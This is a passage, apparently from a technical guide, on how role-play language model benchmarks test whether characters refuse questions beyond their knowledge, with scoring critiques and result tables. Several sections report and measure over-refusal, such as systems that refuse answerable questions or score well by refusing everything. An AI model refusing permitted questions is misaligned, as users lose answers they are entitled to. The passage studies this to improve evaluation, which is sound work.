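The four-way method rewards the reply that invents two sons and gives no credit for the correction. The judge would probably have recognised the blacksmith if he had added that there was no cradle by the forge yet, but that detail would not have made the correction any better. TimeChara's rule fails the reply with the invented sons but passes the other three, because none of them contradicts the fact that the blacksmith has no children. Only RoleKE-Bench's rule distinguishes the correction from all the other replies.

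A judge that isn't given the true fact could not reliably choose between the first two replies. It might even score the reply with the invented sons higher, since that reply fits what the user said.

RoleKE-Bench fails three replies for three different reasons, but its verdict doesn't record those reasons, which a developer would want to know because the remedies differ. Inventing sons could call for better use of the profile, while the disclaimer could call for a clearer instruction to stay in character. Recording what each reply did, as well as whether it passed, would show the developer which problem to fix.

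### What to put in the judge's prompt

For each reply, the judge needs:

- The user's message and any earlier turns that affect its meaning. If the message stays hidden, the judge cannot tell whether the reply addressed it.
- The true fact and the false claim, each clearly marked. For a question beyond the character's knowledge, state what the character could not know and why.
- The moment at which the character is speaking, if the answer depends on it.
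- The kind of reply the query calls for: correction, puzzlement or declining. Say whether "that's after my time" is acceptable.
- The instructions that the role-play model received, including whether it may say that it is an AI.
- A rule for replies that ignore the claim, and another for replies that correct it but then reveal something else the character should not know.
- A short example of a pass and a fail for the same kind of query. The fail should have a convincing voice, so that the judge does not treat style as evidence of knowledge.
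- A request to quote the words that decide the matter before giving a verdict.
- A fixed set of labels, such as "corrected", "accepted", "avoided", "broke character" and "unclear". People should read the unclear cases.
- An instruction to ignore how well the reply captures the character's voice. If voice matters, score it with a separate prompt.

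## Adding questions the character can answer

If every question in a test lies beyond the character's knowledge, a model that always refuses would earn full marks, even from a perfect judge. Han and colleagues' compliance questions have this weakness, because the right response to each is to abstain. Some other tests include questions the character can answer. Liu and colleagues put ordinary questions in RoleRef partly to catch excessive refusal, and Zhang checked that models still used facts their characters were allowed to know.

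Tang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ERABAL, introduced KBF-QA (Knowledge Boundary Fidelity) in *Staying In Character*. The character can answer 2,442 of the test's 4,386 multiple-choice questions and should refuse the other 1,944.

### Two questions for Dr Seward

The questions come from seven novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, and the poem *Paradise Lost*. A language model drafted them scene by scene. The researchers, who had read all eight books, checked each question against its scene and discarded any where it was unclear whether the character could know the answer. Each question is set at a fixed point in the story and has four possible answers, plus a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge".

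Two of the questions are for Dr Seward, the asylum doctor in *Dracula*. The first is where his patient went on the night Seward saw him slip away. Seward and his attendants found the patient in the grounds of a deserted house, so he should pick that answer. The second is whom his dear friend mimicked in private before her illness worsened. The friend, Lucy, had decided to imitate Mina Harker by keeping a diary, but she wrote this only in the diary. Nothing suggests Seward has learned of it by then, so he should refuse.

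BookWorld, an earlier system that builds characters from novels, got both questions wrong. In its answers, the patient went to a ruined churchyard and Lucy mimicked a Mr Swales. The reply about Mr Swales is false, so it reveals no secret, but it still fails because Seward claims knowledge he doesn't have.

The wording of these two questions may reveal whether Seward knows the answer, since "you saw" suggests that he does and "in private" suggests that he doesn't. A model could use such clues without tracking what Seward has experienced, though two examples can't show how common the clues are. TimeChara avoids this problem where it uses the same question about the Invisibility Cloak for Ron and Hermione, because only the character changes.

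### Who could know each fact

To decide which questions a character can answer, Tang and colleagues broke the books into 12,468 short facts and tagged each one with the characters who could know it. A language model proposed the tags and gave a reason for each, and the researchers checked them against the text. A character can qualify in four ways:

| Way of knowing | Fact | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
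| Taking part | In *A Study in Scarlet*, Drebber went to Euston Station | Stangerson, who travelled with him |
| Watching | The same | Jefferson Hope, who followed them |
| Belonging to an organisation | In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs in the Reform Club | People at the club |
| Common knowledge | In *Tom Sawyer*, summer evenings are long | Tom, Huckleberry Finn and Joe Harper |

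If the character's name is on the fact at that point in the story, the question is answerable. If not, the character should refuse.

None of the four ways clearly covers hearing about an event from someone else. The Euston fact, for example, comes from a scene in which Hope, under arrest, tells the story to Holmes, Watson and others. They all know about Euston by the end of the scene, but the published tag lists only Hope and Stangerson. Tang and colleagues may have corrected such gaps when they reassessed the tags for the moment at which each question is set. If a gap remained in a question for Watson, the answer key would count his correct answer as a mistake.

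### A score of zero for refusing everything

Tang and colleagues measure two rates. Recall is the share of answerable questions for which the model picks the right answer, and refusal is the share of unanswerable questions for which it picks the fifth option. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of its parts, and weight it by the number of questions of each kind:

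score = (2,442 + 1,944) / (2,442 / recall + 1,944 / refusal)

The formula printed in the paper has the refusal rate in both terms of the denominator. This must be a misprint, because the recall rate would then have no effect and a model that refused everything would score 100%. The corrected formula above reproduces all 11 published scores to within 0.1 points.

For plain retrieval from the whole book, recall was 63.8% and refusal 10.0%:

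4,386 / (2,442 / 0.638 + 1,944 / 0.100) = 4,386 / (3,828 + 19,440) = 18.9%

For ReverieMem, the researchers' own system, recall was 68.1% and refusal 81.2%:

4,386 / (2,442 / 0.681 + 1,944 / 0.812) = 4,386 / (3,586 + 2,394) = 73.3%

A model that always refuses has a recall of zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so Tang and colleagues set the score to zero whenever either rate is zero. The same model would get 1,944 of the 4,386 questions right, a plain accuracy of 44.3%.

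The table compares the two measures, with all figures in percentages. The plain accuracies and the rows for always refusing and random guessing are calculated from the question counts, and the other figures come from Tang and colleagues.

| Method | Recall | Refusal | Plain accuracy | KBF-QA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refusing | 0 | 100 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Guessing at random | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
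| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 18.9 |
| RAPTOR | 66.4 | 8.7 | 40.8 | 16.8 |
| HippoRAG | 65.4 | 11.3 | 41.4 | 20.9 |
| ComoRAG | 33.0 | 45.9 | 38.7 | 37.7 |
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

A model that refused every question would have higher plain accuracy than all six of the methods that Tang and colleagues compared with their own. Including answerable questions is therefore not enough if the scoring lets correct refusals make up for wrong answers to them. The harmonic mean also penalizes models that refuse too rarely. Plain retrieval scored slightly below random guessing because it chose the refusal option half as often.

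### Why searching the whole book spoils refusal

Plain retrieval raised recall by 27 points and lowered refusal by 28 points compared with giving the model only a character profile. Both changes occurred because, as in TimeChara, the search does not account for which character is answering.

When someone asks Seward where his patient went, the search is likely to find a helpful passage, the scene in which he recaptures the man. But the best match for a question about whom Lucy mimicked is her diary entry, which puts the answer in the model's prompt. Mina Harker's name is also among the options, so the model would have to ignore both to refuse.

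In TimeChara, searching only the text up to the character's point in the story removed some of the harm, but that cut-off wouldn't help with Seward. Lucy has already written the entry when he gets the question, but he doesn't know about it because he hasn't read her diary. The system therefore needs to track who has access to each fact as well as when it arose.

More elaborate retrieval methods had the same problem. RAPTOR, which searches summaries of the text as well as the text itself, and HippoRAG, which links facts in a network, had refusal rates close to that of plain retrieval. ComoRAG, designed for long stories, refused correctly much more often, but its recall was lower than with no retrieval.

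### What the tags contribute

In ReverieMem, a language model first summarizes every scene from the point of view of each character present, without seeing later scenes. Given a question, the system finds the character's most relevant summaries, and the model writes a more specific question about whatever detail is missing. The system searches for that detail only among facts tagged with the character's name, and repeats the step until it has enough to answer or reaches a fixed limit. The final prompt instructs the model to admit, in the character's voice, when its memories don't support an answer. It also includes samples of how the character speaks in similar moods, to guide style.

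Tang and colleagues then removed or scrambled parts of the system:

| Version of ReverieMem | Recall | Refusal | KBF-QA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Same facts, no tags | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, shuffled tags | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| No scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| No tagged facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |

Without the tags, refusal fell by 31 points, which is good evidence that the tags matter. Refusal was still 40 points higher than with plain retrieval, so other parts of the system must help too, perhaps the scene summaries or the instruction to admit gaps. Recall also fell, possibly because the search now returned facts about other characters' affairs, which crowded out the useful ones.

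The shuffled-tag result is the best argument for including answerable questions as controls. Shuffling the tags gave characters access to facts more or less at random, yet refusal dropped by only four points, so a test with no answerable questions would have rated this version almost as highly as the complete system. Recall, however, fell to less than half its original level. The characters had presumably lost access to many facts about their own lives and refused because they could find nothing relevant.

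The version with no tagged facts had the highest refusal rate and would have come first on a test made only of questions to refuse. Its overall score of 17.8% was close to plain retrieval's 18.9%, although it refused nearly everything and plain retrieval refused nearly nothing. A developer would need separate rates for questions to refuse and questions to answer to know which problem to fix.

Removing the scene summaries improved recall, so the complete system gives up about 11 points of recall to gain 34 points of refusal. That tradeoff seems good for a mystery game, where one leaked secret can spoil the plot, but it may be poor for a companion character, whose users would soon notice if it kept forgetting its own past.

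### The same tags in the answer key and the system

Tang and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning system, ReverieMem, and both use the same tags. The tags determine which questions a character should refuse and which facts ReverieMem can find. On every unanswerable question, ReverieMem's search therefore excludes exactly the fact being asked about. The six other methods did not have this advantage.

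Sharing the tags also hides mistakes in them. Suppose a tag wrongly leaves out Watson. The answer key then counts a refusal as correct, and ReverieMem will probably refuse because it can't find the fact. It gets a point for a wrong reply, while a method that answers correctly from the text loses one.

ReverieMem's 34.6-point lead over BookWorld, the next best method, is thus better evidence of the value of accurate tags than of how the system would do against an independent answer key. Tang and colleagues checked the questions and tags themselves and leave re-annotation by outsiders to future work. They also ran every method in this test on a single model, GPT-5 mini. Giving the tags to another method would show how much of the lead comes from the rest of ReverieMem's design.

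However, the shared tags didn't make the test trivial. ReverieMem failed 18.8% of the unanswerable questions (about 365) even though its search excluded the relevant fact. The model may have remembered the fact from its training, inferred something from the scene summaries or guessed.

### Reasons for refusing in RoleMRC

A character may refuse a question because the information is missing or because the subject is beyond its abilities. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests these two reasons separately. It uses machine reading comprehension (MRC), in which a model answers questions about a passage of text, but has the model answer as a character.

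The cases vary in whether the passage contains the answer and whether the character can give it. Suitable responses fall into four categories, "Answer", "No Answer", "Refusal" and "Attempt", but not every combination of passage and ability has its own category. In the "No Answer" cases, the passage doesn't settle the question, and the sample replies say that the character can't answer "based on the passages". In the "Refusal" cases, the passage has little to do with the character, and the sample replies give the limits of the character's "knowledge and skills" as the reason for not answering. In the "Attempt" cases, the character should try to answer.

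Suppose the character is a pastry cook. If she reads a passage about bread ovens and a user asks for a baking time that it doesn't give, she should say that the passage leaves it out. If the passage is about heart surgery, she should say that the subject is beyond her. Saying only that the passage leaves out the answer would be misleading here, because it would suggest that she could advise on surgery if she had a better textbook.

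The two kinds of refusal also test different abilities. When the passage lacks the answer, the model only has to detect that, as a general assistant would. But it may have to withhold an answer that is in its prompt when the subject is beyond the character's knowledge.

*RoleMRC* penalises over-refusal, since its judge gives no credit when a character refuses a question within its range. But the results combine answers and refusals in one accuracy figure for each model. This figure can be used to rank models on the whole task, but not to tell whether a model refuses too often or too rarely. If half the questions were answerable, a model that refused 40% of those and handled everything else correctly would score 80%. A model that answered 40% of the questions it should have refused and handled everything else correctly would get the same score.

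### Counting unnecessary refusals

Even KBF-QA's separate recall rate doesn't directly measure over-refusal, because it counts both wrong answers and refusals as failures. BookWorld, for example, failed the question about Seward's patient by choosing the wrong place. ReverieMem failed 31.9% of its answerable questions, and the published scores don't show how many of those failures were refusals. To find out, a tester has to sort replies to answerable questions into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The over-refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of answerable questions.

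Studies outside role-play often report a related figure, refusal precision, which is the share of a model's refusals that were justified. *REMem* (2026) uses it to compare memory systems for AI agents. One of them, Graphiti, refused 83.6% of the questions it should have refused, more than any other system. But only 38.9% of its 954 refusals were justified, so about 583 were unnecessary. The study's own system made about 92 unnecessary refusals, but refused only 56.8% of the questions it should have refused.

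Precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. With equal numbers of each, 89% of its refusals are justified. That falls to 47% with nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, a mix that may be closer to ordinary conversation. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and its over-refusal rate stays at 10%.

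*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of training methods meant to reduce hallucination, deals with this by using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of unanswerable questions refused. A model that always refuses has a precision of 50% and refuses every unanswerable question, so its F1 is 67%, much higher than its score would be on KBF-QA. In the study, the model that refused most readily had the lowest precision but the highest F1 on every set of questions. That model may well have been the best, but F1 alone would not establish this, because it does not measure whether the model's answers are correct.

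Answerable questions also have to be scored to be useful. SelfAware, which tests whether language models recognise questions without a definite answer, includes 2,337 answerable questions chosen to resemble its 1,032 unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to abstain, uses SelfAware but reports only how often models refuse the unanswerable questions, so a model that always refused would score highest.

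Messages with a false premise need their own controls, to catch models that contradict users who are right. The simplest control is the same message with a true premise. If a tester asks Harry why he and Ron considered swimming to Hogwarts, another run should ask why they flew there. If a tester compliments a newly married character on educating their children, a character with grown-up children should get the same compliment. A model that has learned to challenge every assumption would correct both false claims, but it would also deny that Harry and Ron flew and that the second character has children.

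## Telling whether the model missed the limit or ignored it

A model playing Shakespeare might name Beth Harmon's chess teacher because it missed that Shakespeare could not have heard of Harmon, or it might have detected this limit and ignored it. A fuller description of Shakespeare's world could help in the first case but would do little in the second. Han and colleagues designed CHARM to distinguish these failures by asking the model two separate questions about the same limit.

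### One question about the limit and one beyond it

CHARM has 40 characters, eight each from the English-speaking countries (Britain and the United States), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional. The model plays the 20 characters that Han and colleagues class as historical. The other 20, classed as contemporary, are people the model should not know about while in character.

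Some questions test the limits of a character's time, using 30 modern concepts such as smartphones. Others test the limits of the character's world, using modern figures from the same region. The two kinds overlap, since Cervantes would not know of Salvador Dalí, who was born centuries later.

For each limit, the model answers a recognition question, such as "Do you know Beth Harmon?", with only "yes" or "no". In a separate run, it answers a compliance question, such as "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" The options for this question are the custodian at her orphanage, a librarian there, the president of the local chess club, a famous author of chess books, and "I cannot answer that question". The custodian is the true answer, but a model playing Shakespeare should choose the last option.

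Combining the two answers gives four outcomes:

| | Refuses to name her teacher | Picks another option |
|---|---|---|
| Says he does not know Beth Harmon | Consistent: he doesn't know her and cannot say who taught her | Compliance gap: he doesn't know her, but says the custodian taught her |
| Says he knows Beth Harmon | Incidental refusal: he knows her, but cannot say who taught her | Recognition failure: he knows her and says the custodian taught her |

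A false answer, such as the president of the chess club, counts as a failure too.

### Results for six models

The table gives percentages. Recognition is a share of the 680 recognition questions, and the next three columns are shares of the 1,332 compliance questions. The last two columns show the compliance gap for each kind of limit.

| Model | Recognised the limit | Abstained | Recognition failure | Compliance gap | Gap, modern concepts | Gap, other worlds |
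|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 21.5 | 37.4 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

The compliance gap was more common than recognition failure in every model. Han and colleagues conclude that character hallucination comes mainly from models ignoring limits they have recognised.

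GPT-5.5's overall gap was 50.3%. It had almost no gap on modern concepts but a gap on 87.8% of other-world questions, more than any other model. A test with only modern concepts would have missed the problem.

Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person are harder for a model to withhold than general modern concepts. The form of the questions may also matter. Their smartphone example is a question about what the character usually does when the battery dies, and none of the answer options can be true of Shakespeare. The question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz question, and one of the options is the true answer.

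### Confirming that the model knows the fact

A model could also pick the custodian by luck. To check, Han and colleagues have the model play Beth Harmon herself and ask who taught her to play chess, with the same five options. If it picks the custodian again, it probably learned the fact in training.

They call a case a parametric override if the model says that the character doesn't know the person, picks the true fact anyway, and picks it again when playing that person. The override rate is:

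override rate = cases that meet all three conditions / cases that meet the first two

GPT-5.5 recognised the limit and picked the true fact in 519 cases. It confirmed the fact in 510 of them, so its rate is 98.3%.

This rate excludes every case where the model picked a false option. The table below adds the number of compliance gaps on other-world questions, calculated from the published percentages, and the share of those gaps that were confirmed overrides.

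| Model | Compliance gaps | Picked the true fact | Confirmed it | Override rate | Share of all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 571 | 60 | 47 | 78.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 510 | 98.3% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 407 | 388 | 388 | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 243 | 212 | 87.2% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 390 | 234 | 189 | 80.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 220 | 101 | 51 | 50.5% | 23% |

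The override explanation fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini well but accounts for few of GPT-4o's failures. GPT-4o picked the true fact in only 60 of its 571 gaps (11%), whereas choosing at random among the four non-refusal answers would give 25%. It seems to have avoided the true answer and picked a false one, perhaps guessing as a Shakespeare who didn't know the answer might. A false answer still fails under CHARM's rules, but it wouldn't spoil a mystery game. GPT-5.5 abstained more often than GPT-4o overall but revealed far more true facts.

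As a further control, Han and colleagues asked the same questions without assigning any role. When the model had already picked the true fact, GPT-5.5 gave it again 95.6% of the time, Gemini 99.5% and GPT-4o 93.3%. Qwen3 had the lowest rate, at 64.4%.

This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the larger models. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, which gave the true fact both without a role and as the other character in only 29.7% of its cases. Neither check shows how much the models know about the questions they got wrong, because the published rates cover only facts they had already picked correctly.

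### Differences between regions

The compliance gap also varied with the region the characters came from. The table shows, in per cent, the average over the six models and the results for two models that depart from the general pattern.

| Region | Average | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 56.0 | 58.2 | 29.3 |
| English-speaking | 48.6 | 38.9 | 19.7 |
| China | 45.7 | 58.2 | 16.4 |
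| Indonesia | 37.9 | 43.5 | 27.0 |
| South Korea | 36.5 | 50.4 | 30.7 |

These averages come from the paper's appendix and match its results for each model. The averages in the main text are 1.5 to 3 points higher, but the regions rank in the same order.

Han and colleagues suggest that models have more knowledge of well-documented Western characters, which makes it harder to keep that knowledge out of their answers. This would explain why GPT-4o had a gap on 90.4% of the Spanish questions but only 49.6% of the Korean ones. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 had its smallest gap on the English-speaking characters, or why Qwen3 had its largest on the Korean ones.

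The mix of questions accounts for part of GPT-5.5's result. Nearly all of its gaps were on other-world questions, which make up 51% of the compliance questions for the English-speaking region and 57% for Spain, China and South Korea. The model plays only four characters per region, so one unusual character can noticeably shift a regional figure. Han and colleagues treat the pattern as a broad tendency. A more direct test would compare the gap for each character with how many facts the model knows about them.

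### Whether "no" means that the model recognised the limit

The right answer to every recognition question is "no", so a model that always said "no" would score 100% without taking its character into account. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to answer "no" to English questions, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. CHARM's published examples are in English, so this tendency could inflate its recognition scores. Qwen3 scored 62.6%, so not every model always says "no", but a weaker tendency could still raise scores.

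The missing control is a set of people the character does know, such as Christopher Marlowe, a fellow playwright, for Shakespeare. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether Shakespeare knows each person in a test, and does so for 91% of the people he couldn't know. If it also answers "no" for only 5% of his acquaintances, it distinguishes the two groups well, but if that figure is 70%, most of its apparent recognition is a general tendency to answer "no".

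A few of the expected answers are also doubtful. Han and colleagues class Rocky Balboa, the boxer from the *Rocky* films, as historical, although their cut-off is 1900. The contemporary characters from his region include Steve Jobs. An American of Rocky's generation could well have heard of Jobs, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer.

Han and colleagues pair only 80 recognition questions about other worlds with 732 compliance questions. Each "yes" or "no" to a recognition question therefore counts about nine times, so a few odd answers can change the results more than the total suggests.

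GPT-4o's published counts imply that it abstained less often where it had said "no" than where it had said "yes". It abstained on 17 of the 588 other-world questions for which it had said "no" (3%), and on 59 of the 144 for which it had said "yes" (41%). If "no" reflected an awareness that guided the model's later answers, abstentions should be more common where it had said "no".

These 144 questions may concern only about 16 pairs of characters, so some obscure people could account for much of the difference. The counts may also be wrong. For GPT-5.5, Llama and Gemma, the number of questions with a recognised limit equals the number of compliance gaps, which would mean that these models never abstained after saying "no". Whatever the cause, the counts provide no evidence that the yes-or-no answers predict abstention.

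### The effect of shared context

The model answers the two questions in separate runs, so it never contradicts itself within a conversation. Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions in one conversation, with the recognition question first. It then abstained on 590 of the 732 other-world questions (80.6%), compared with 76 (10.4%) in separate runs.

This may mean that the recognition question prompted the model to take the character's knowledge into account. It could also mean that the model was keeping its answer consistent with its earlier statement that Shakespeare did not know Beth Harmon. Han and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations, and treat the result from separate runs as a lower bound on how well the model can comply.

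A tester could also ask questions the character should be able to answer. For example, after Shakespeare says he doesn't know Beth Harmon, the tester could ask him who wrote *Doctor Faustus*. A model that keeps track of what he knows should answer Marlowe, but one that is only repeating a pattern of denial might refuse. Either way, developers may find it worth trying the recognition question first, as long as the character still answers what it should.

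### The effect of listed options

The list of options may also encourage the model to answer. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested this with unanswerable questions about images. In one category, GPT-4o abstained on 57.1% of questions when it was given options and on 89.2% when it was not. No one could answer those questions, whereas CHARM's questions have answers that the model may know, so the effect on role-play could be larger or smaller.

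The effect of adding a way to decline depends on the question format. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that three models mostly answered well. On true-or-false questions, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy barely changed. Replacing "Unknown" with a random, unrelated word had a similar effect on the true-or-false questions, so choosing "Unknown" is not always a sign of doubt.

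CHARM's prompt may also make the model more likely to answer. It instructs the model both to "select the correct answer" and to choose the one the character would most likely give. For Shakespeare these instructions conflict, because the custodian is the correct answer but Shakespeare wouldn't know it. The prompt doesn't mention that the character's knowledge has limits or that the model should respect them.

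*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offers a way to measure how much listing the true answer leads a model to choose it instead of abstaining. It tests models on Arctic science with pairs of multiple-choice questions that share the same wording, three wrong answers and an option to abstain. One version also includes the right answer, and the other has a fourth wrong answer in its place. In CHARM, a tester could replace the custodian with another false option. If the model playing Shakespeare then refused much more often, the presence of the true answer would explain many of the failures.

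CHARM's 736 verification questions could reveal over-refusal. Each has a refusal option, but the character should answer, as when Beth Harmon is asked to name her teacher. Han and colleagues use these questions only to confirm overrides. Reporting how often each model refused across the full set would show whether a model with a high abstention score, such as Gemini, also refuses when it should answer.

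### Why GPT-4o did so well on RoleRef

GPT-4o abstained on only 10.4% of CHARM's other-world questions in separate runs, but scored 1.99 out of 2 on questions of this kind in RoleRef, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues. The model appears to have failed CHARM's test despite an almost perfect score on RoleRef's.

RoleRef's scoring is too strict to account for the difference, even though it averages nine criteria. A reply that scored zero on the two criteria for noticing a problem and refusing, and full marks on the other seven, would average about 1.56 out of 2. GPT-4o averaged 1.99, so at most about 3% of its replies could have failed in this way.

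GPT-4o may have been a lenient judge, since it scored its own replies, but there is some evidence against this. The five fans who scored Llama-3-8B gave it 1.94 on other-world questions, the same score GPT-4o had given it.

The instructions are a more likely cause. RoleRef's prompt includes an instruction to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge, while CHARM's prompt has nothing about this limit. In Bai and colleagues' tests with historical figures, Llama and Gemma declined far more often when the prompt included the limit explicitly.

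The format also differs, because a model replying freely to a question about Aunt Petunia can say it has never heard of her without seeing a list of possible answers. But in CHARM's shared-context run, GPT-4o abstained on most questions with the same options once it had said that the character didn't know the person, which suggests that the list is not the main obstacle to abstaining.

A tester could settle the matter by running CHARM's questions in four versions, with and without the instruction to refuse, and with and without the options. Until then, RoleRef's result is the better guide to how a role-play model behaves when it replies freely and has clear instructions about its limits. CHARM's result is a warning about what can happen when the prompt doesn't state those limits.

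### A similar gap in predicting what people will do

Models show a similar gap when they predict someone else's behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who don't know something important. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after telling the model that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

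Mary cannot see into the can, so the correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, will pay for the can, and is not to blame. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including for models the researchers added later. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
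| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that people like Mary were unaware, but its predictions of what they would do were no better than chance. Its judgments of their behavior were correct far less often than chance, as if Mary had known the food was bad when she bought it. Human participants, tested on a sample of 50 stories, were much more consistent across the three types of question.

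In SimpleToM, as in CHARM, the right answer to every awareness question is "no". A habit of answering negatively would raise the awareness score and lower the judgment score, because the right judgment is always that the person acted reasonably. But it wouldn't explain the low scores on predicting behaviour, where the model chooses between two actions. Gu and colleagues also tried other wordings of the judgment question, including whether the person was wrong to act that way, where the right answer is "no". The three models they tested still scored below 30%, so habit alone is unlikely to explain the gap between awareness and judgment.

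Reminding a model of its own answer helped here as well. When the prompt included the awareness question and the model's own answer, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude's from 67.0% to 96.9%. GPT-4o's judgments improved only to 42.2%, still below chance.

Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. In its reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control, but did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake. When the prompt also included an instruction to consider what each person was aware of, the score reached 87.4%.

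In SimpleToM, the model doesn't speak as a character, and it gets the hidden fact from the story instead of recalling it from training. The gap between stating what someone knows and acting on it can therefore also appear when the fact is in the prompt.

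## Testing facts that are in the prompt but hidden from the character

In a game, a model has to speak as a character like Mary, the shopper with the mouldy chips, rather than answer questions about her. Its prompt may describe the whole scene and note what each character could perceive. Zhang tested whether role-play models follow such notes, using 480 scenes with speech the character could not hear or understand, actions they could not see, or messages they could not read.

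In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, an invented volunteer in a coastal town. The prompt briefly describes her and records one event, in which someone called Alex says, "The glove is in the church." A field beside the remark marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks her what she has learned about the item and where it is. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, replied as Mira that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". When asked separately whether Mira had heard the remark, the same model answered "No".

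Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters and similar agents in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*. The most common design, found in 24 of the papers, puts the character's description, recent conversation, the state of the world and rules into a single prompt. The model received the full scene in five papers and part of it in 33. Even a partial record can contain facts hidden from the character, since a list of everything nearby may include things behind the character that it can't see.

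### Two scenes that differ in one fact

If Mira mentions a church, the model may have used Alex's remark or simply guessed. To separate the two, Zhang wrote a twin for every scene that changes only the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. A program then checks which scene's object or place each reply names, and calculates:

net use = share of replies naming their own scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

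A model that ignores the remark names the church equally often in both scenes. That answer counts towards the first share in one scene and the second in the other, so the guesses cancel out.

The invented counts below show how this works. Two models each give 100 replies to each scene, and no reply names both facts.

| Model | What Alex says | Replies naming the glove or church | Replies naming the broom or stairwell |
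|---|---|---|---|
| Only guesses | The glove is in the church | 10 | 5 |
| Only guesses | The broom is in the stairwell | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the remark in 60% of replies | The glove is in the church | 64 | 2 |
| Uses the remark in 60% of replies | The broom is in the stairwell | 4 | 62 |

The guessing model names the fact from its own scene in 15 of 200 replies (10 + 5) and the fact from the twin scene in another 15 (5 + 10), so its net use is zero. A tester who ran only the church scene would have concluded that the model leaked the secret 10% of the time. The other model names the fact from its own scene in 126 of 200 replies and the fact from the twin scene in six. Its net use is 63% − 3% = 60 percentage points, which matches how often it used the remark.

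A character who never reported anything would also have a net use of zero, so Zhang added answerable controls, in which the character can perceive the same event. Mira's control differs only in that the field marks the remark as audible. Permitted use is the share of replies to these controls that name the fact. A good role-play model should have a net use near zero and a permitted use near 100%.

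Two further checks use separate prompts. The first is a question about whether the character could hear or understand the speech, which tests whether the model recognizes the character's limits. The second is a request to translate any foreign speech, because a model that can't read Japanese can't reveal what was said in it.

### Speech the character cannot hear or understand

Zhang's first set of scenes uses Kerry, Rogue and Panam, three characters from a role-playing game. Each is present while someone speaks, and a companion who missed the speech then asks about it. The speech is either in a language the character doesn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English that the character can't hear.

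Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke, and 72.2 points when a note marked English speech as inaudible. Every model was above 45 points in both conditions.

These figures are averages over several questions. When the companion asked directly what had been said, net use was about 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech. With foreign speech, net use was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

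Most models had read the notes correctly. Ten of the 11 recognised, in at least 87% of the foreign-speech scenes, that the character could not understand what was said. In the scenes where a model recognised this, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than across all scenes. As in CHARM, recognising the limit did not ensure that a model followed it. One reply states the limit and then breaks it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

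A few models misread the notes. In all 288 scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the foreign speech. Phi-4 identified speech as inaudible in only 34% of scenes, and Nemotron-3-Nano did so in 54%. A clearer note might help these models more than the others.

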